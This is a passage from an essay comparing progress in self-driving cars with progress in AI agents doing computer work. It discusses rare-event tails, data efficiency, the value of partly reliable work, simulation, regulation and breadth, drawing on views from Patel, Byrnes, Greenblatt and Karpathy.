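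Agents that learn from real work would still face the tail. Patel expects the first thousand consulting agents to learn a great deal from their assignments and the next thousand less, and he doubts that the millionth would meet anything important that all the others had missed. Under the power laws from the first section, this depends on how steeply the tail falls. If each agent meets situations at random, going from a thousand agents to a million cuts the share of situations that none has met about 32-fold, or 1.5 nines, with the i^-2 tail, but only tenfold with the i^-1.5 tail.

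### A teenager's hours of practice

Driving is also often cited to show that people need much less data than machines to learn a skill. Patel writes that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even counting the teenager's roughly sixteen years of earlier experience of the physical world, he estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data.

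Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain learns and what that implies for AI, uses a figure of 30 hours for how long a person takes to learn to drive. A critic objected that those hours follow nearly two decades of preparation, so comparing them with all of Waymo's data is unfair. Byrnes agreed, but said his point was that no known algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive as well as a person from 30 hours in a car. He argued that if one existed, somebody would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

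The critic answered that such a system might be too big for a car. Tesla's current onboard computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most about 32 billion weights, while the brain has about 150 trillion connections between its cells. Smaller models generally need more data to reach the same ability. The critic gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing algorithm could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Nobody has tried it, so the disagreement is unresolved.

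Patel doubts that model size can explain most of the gap. In the standard formula for training language models, one part of the error shrinks as the model grows and another shrinks as the data grows. When a developer balances the two, making the model infinitely large would remove only the first part, and the model could then reach the original error with about a tenth of the data. That leaves most of a thousandfold gap unexplained. However, the formula describes a model learning from scratch, and a trained model can often pick up a new notation from a single example in its context.

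If the critic is right about size, part of driving's slow progress has no counterpart in computer work, because agents run in data centres and can be much larger than the models in cars. If Byrnes is right, agents and cars lack the same ability, and developers have to make up for it with more experience. That may still be worthwhile, because Waymo can copy what it learns into all of its roughly 4,500 cars, whereas each teenager has to practise separately. If Waymo uses 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a teenager, that is between a fifth and about twice as much experience per car. An AI company can run far more copies of an agent than Waymo has cars. The extra experience is less worthwhile the more local the skill is, and not worthwhile at all for the biologist's slides.

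### A trend that already includes better environments

The argument from driving predicts that progress will slow as the easy environments run out. In 2025 some people expected the opposite, a leap in ability once AI companies replaced their poor environments with good ones. Greenblatt doubted this because he thought better environments had already produced a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. On his view, further improvements would help to continue a trend that would otherwise have slowed, which also counts against a stall.

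He argued that a steady trend is usually made of many advances, most of which seem enormous to the people working on them. When a company puts more effort into environments, it takes that effort away from other work that was probably almost as useful. He counted perhaps two breakthroughs in the previous twenty years that had clearly broken the trend: deep learning at scale, from 2012, and training large models to generate text, from GPT-1 on. He did not rule out another such breakthrough, or a loss of momentum if new ideas ran out.

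Events have since supported his argument against a stall more than his argument against a jump. In September 2025 he extrapolated that in three years agents would complete half of the self-contained, easily checked tasks that take a professional a month. By March 2026 he thought they could already do this for software. He cited other reasons for the acceleration, so better environments may not have caused it, and his narrower claim may still be correct.

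However, as with the nines in driving, progress can be steady while the effort it requires rises, and Greenblatt's explanation assumes that effort grows exponentially. Patel makes a similar complaint about compute. He cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord, based on OpenAI's published charts, that a gain comparable to one GPT generation would take about a million times as much RL compute. The estimate covers only compute, so better methods and environments could greatly reduce the amount needed. Greenblatt expects companies to keep paying for both.

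### The two fields side by side

Driving and computer work differ in at least eight ways that affect how long reliable agents should take to develop. The last column of the table shows the direction in which each difference shifts the forecast from a baseline in which agents take as long as self-driving cars did.

| | Driving | Computer work | Forecast for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an error | Often injury or death | Usually lost time, sometimes a data leak or lost money | Sooner for most work |
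| Chance to undo or retry | None after a crash | Good for code and drafts, poor for payments and sent messages | Sooner |
| Value of partly reliable work | Limited, since somebody has to watch the whole trip | High where checking is quicker than doing | Sooner |
| Realism of simulation | Good for roads and sensors, less so for people's behaviour | Near exact for code, fair for websites, poor for courts or markets | Sooner for code, later for work that depends on people |
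| Speed of iteration | Road tests take time and put people at risk | Thousands of attempts can run at once | Sooner |
| Regulation | Often a permit before driverless service | Usually no permit, except in licensed professions | Sooner for unlicensed work |
| Breadth of the domain | One job | Thousands of jobs, with local variations | Later |
| Shared skills from pretraining | Few in the early years | Many from the start | Sooner |

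The two fields probably differ most in how much partly reliable work is worth. Suppose a job takes a worker an hour and costs $50, and checking an agent's version takes ten minutes. If the worker redoes every failure, the agent saves money if it succeeds more than about 17% of the time, ignoring the cost of running it. At a success rate of 41%, it saves about $12 per job. A person supervising a car has to watch for the whole trip, so the car saves no labour until it can drive alone. Tesla has 1.7 million paying customers for supervised driving, but they are buying convenience rather than saved labour.

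This undermines the premise that agents must be extremely reliable before they are worth much. It also gives AI companies income while they work on the later nines of reliability, which Cruise never had on a useful scale. The advantage shrinks when checking is slow. If it takes 50 minutes to check an hour's work, the agent has to succeed more than 83% of the time to save time. For a legal memo or a security-critical program, a proper check may take nearly as long as doing the work.

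Retries have the same weakness. An agent can restore a file or rerun a failed program, but only if someone or something notices the failure. An agent that confidently misreads a contract won't ask for help, just as Waymo's cars didn't before they entered the construction zones. Undoing mistakes therefore helps most with visible failures, while the hidden ones remain to be fixed in later nines of reliability.

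Agents in programming have an advantage over cars in simulation and speed, since their training environment can be an exact copy of the real one. Patel calls work "grindable" if an agent can attempt it thousands of times in parallel from the same starting point. He thinks agents were slow to master websites partly because Amazon would block a thousand agents practising at its checkout, so somebody had to build a copy first. Machines can now do much of that building, but they can't make a realistic copy of an election or a new business, where the result may take years and depends on how thousands of people react. Cars have an advantage over agents in that kind of work, because a drive ends within hours and an observer can usually tell whether it went well.

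Agents can also meet rare situations sooner because they do so many jobs. If agents did ten million jobs a day, one of them would meet a one-in-a-billion situation about every 100 days. At half a million rides a week, Waymo would take about 38 years to meet one. Koopman's heavy tail was so hard to overcome because of this wait, so agents have a large advantage if the company notices the failure and is allowed to use the customer's data for training. Patel complains that AI companies were throwing away most of what their models could learn from real use.

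Regulation slowed self-driving cars less than the carmakers' forecasts might suggest, so its absence won't save agents much time. Karpathy expects agents to face similar legal and insurance problems, and even pranks like putting a traffic cone on a Waymo to stop it. He also expects agents to have remote human staff who help them, as self-driving cars do. Such staff would make an agent useful sooner, but could also make it look more independent than it is.

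Patel objected to Karpathy that driving took so long largely because developers had to build basic perception and common sense, which language models already have from pretraining. Moving an agent into a new profession might then be like moving a finished driverless car to a new city, which is difficult but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy was not sure how much of this pretraining really provides, and said models still had many gaps. Waymo's expansion shows that cities can become quick to add once a system drives well. But two cities have the same kind of task and the same standard of success, whereas a tax return and a bathroom design share neither, and the best models' low scores on tax assignments suggest that some professions will be much harder to add than a new city.

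Karpathy thinks breadth could make agents harder than cars, since driving is only one of thousands of things people do. But breadth also lets an AI company sell programming first and leave surgery notes for later, while a taxi has to complete every part of a trip. Varied work also provides the varied training that seems to favour general strategies. Neither advantage helps much with knowledge that exists in only one workplace. An agent that starts work in the biologist's laboratory, for example, has to find out how the staff prepare their slides. Driving has no close equivalent, because road signs and traffic laws are public and nearly the same for everyone, so a driverless car can rely on them on a new street.
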